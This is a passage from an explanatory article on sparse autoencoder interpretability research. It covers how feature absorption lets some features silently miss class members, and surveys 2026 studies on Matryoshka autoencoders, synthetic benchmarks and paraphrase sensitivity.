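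Another feature, 1085, fires on variants of "short". Its direction is only about a fifth as similar to the probe for S as feature 6510's is, but it is about five times as active on "short", so it contributes a similar amount of "starts with S". Chanin and colleagues found that ablating feature 1085 reduced the model's preference for the correct letter far more than ablating any other feature. After they removed the part of its direction that matched the probe, ablating it no longer had a significant effect. Feature 1085 was therefore representing the first letter of "short" in place of feature 6510.

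This happens because training penalizes feature activations. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are perpendicular directions of length 1, both present in the model's activations on the word "short". The autoencoder can learn a separate feature for each, or a "short" feature that points halfway between the two. The table shows the feature activations needed for a perfect reconstruction.

| Word | Separate features | With absorption |
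|---|---|---|
| "sun" | S: 1 | S: 1 |
| "short" | S: 1, "short": 1 | S: 0, "short": 1.41 |
| Total for both words | 3 | 2.41 |

Absorption lets the autoencoder reconstruct inputs equally well with fewer active features, so training favours it whenever one feature always implies another. Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation with four known features. When the features were independent, the autoencoder recovered all of them. The researchers then made one feature, present on 5% of inputs, occur only with another that was present on 25%. The autoencoder's feature for the more common one did not activate when the rarer one was present, which gives it a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.8. A list of its strongest activations would not reveal the 20% of cases it missed.

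To measure absorption in real models, they looked for words on which all the main features for a letter were inactive but the probe was correct. They counted a case only if one other feature pointed partly in the probe's direction and had by far the largest effect when ablated. This rule probably undercounts absorption, since it excludes cases where several features together take the place of the main ones. They still found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, with more in wider autoencoders and in those with fewer active features per token.

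Changing the number of active features mostly exchanged one kind of error for another. With few active features, the first-letter features had high precision and low recall, and with many they had the reverse. None of the autoencoders matched the probes. (The term absorption is not entirely settled: Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use it for the opposite outcome, in which one general feature replaces several specific ones.)

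### A name with exceptions

Feature 6510 has an F1 of 0.81 for words that start with S, so its precision and recall must each be at least 0.68. It therefore easily meets Gale and colleagues' middle standard for a detector, which requires more than 0.5 on both.

However, F1 reflects how many members of the class a feature misses but not which ones, and absorption determines which members those are. The German neuron's errors would mostly average out over a long passage, but feature 6510 will presumably miss "short" however often the word appears. This matters little for estimating how many words in a text begin with S, but much more for using a feature as an alarm. Tian and colleagues give the example of a feature for harmful requests, which may miss every request of one kind if that kind has its own feature. Chanin and colleagues have the same concern about features for bias or deception,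 and warn that autoencoder features may be "inherently unreliable classifiers".

A supposed French detector that responds only to nouns could be renamed "French nouns", but a narrower name does not solve the problem for feature 6510. Its corrected label would be "starts with S, except for 'short' and any other word that another feature has absorbed". *Tree SAE* (2026) describes a similar feature for female names that does not activate on "Lily". Researchers cannot guess these exceptions from the label's meaning, so they have to search for them.

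Labeling a group of features would be more accurate. The main Arabic feature and the one that fires on "al-" together detect more Arabic than either does alone. Detecting the letter S would require adding up every feature's activation, weighted by how closely its direction matches the probe's direction for "starts with S". On "short", feature 1085 would then supply what feature 6510 lacks. But the probe could detect the letter directly from the model's activations, so the autoencoder would add little as a detector, though it might still help explain what else is active.

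The model's activations for "short" contained its first letter, and the model used that information correctly. The gap came from how the autoencoder divided the activations into features, so it is not a misrepresentation by the network in Harding's sense.

### Attempts to close the gaps

The best-known remedy is the Matryoshka autoencoder. It is trained to reconstruct the activations using only a small first group of features, then using a larger group that includes the first, and so on. Suppose the first group contains a "starts with S" feature but not a "short" feature. If "starts with S" doesn't fire on the word "short", the first reconstruction gets worse. Training therefore pushes general features to fire on all members of their class.

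Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, tested this design on artificial activations built from 16,384 known features, many arranged in hierarchies such as animal, dog and golden retriever. Because they knew when each feature was present, they could calculate precision and recall exactly. Matryoshka autoencoders were the best detectors, with an average F1 of about 0.88, although they reconstructed the activations relatively poorly. Probes trained with the correct labels reached an F1 of 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features.

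Every concept in this test was a direction by design, so the autoencoders' failures can't be explained by the possibility that language models may not store concepts as directions, as some defenders of autoencoders suggest. The autoencoders had only 4,096 features, too few to give each concept its own, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that autoencoders for real language models also have too few. In the study by Tian and colleagues, Matryoshka autoencoders also lost sensitivity as they got wider.

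Two other papers from 2026 report less absorption. *C²R* (2026) adds a training term that encourages consistency across samples, and reports the lowest absorption of the methods it compares, including on an 8-billion-parameter model. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) reduces absorption in Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B by breaking up patterns of words that often occur together. This approach seems unlikely to remove absorption completely, because changing the surrounding text cannot separate "short" from its first letter.

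High scores for individual features also need a baseline. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) fixed parts of autoencoders at random values before training and found that probes on a few selected features still predicted concepts well. Among tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by chance. An F1 of 0.81 is stronger evidence that a feature detects a concept if random features selected by the same search score much lower.

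Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, tested whether a feature that fires on a text also fires on a paraphrase of it. They studied autoencoders that keep only the *k* highest-scoring features on each input. A feature just above the cut-off can drop out because a change of wording moves another feature ahead of it. Features closest to the cut-off dropped out 94.1% of the time, and those furthest from it 0.6% of the time.

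For the less common features in GPT-2, average sensitivity to paraphrases fell from 0.645 to 0.497 as *k* rose from 32 to 128, while the autoencoder's width made almost no difference. Training that keeps a text's active features ranked above competing features when the text is paraphrased raised sensitivity from 0.467 to 0.555 on new texts. The same training did not help on Gemma 2 9B, where sensitivity was 0.647 before and 0.639 after.

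These results conflict with those of Tian and colleagues, who found that width lowers sensitivity and that more active features raise it. The two studies used different models and tests. Huang, Jiang and colleagues also averaged the activations over each text before giving them to the autoencoder, which had learned its features from single tokens. Features from many different words could then have taken up the limited places within the cut-off. Running both tests on the same autoencoders, one token at a time, would show whether the disagreement is real.
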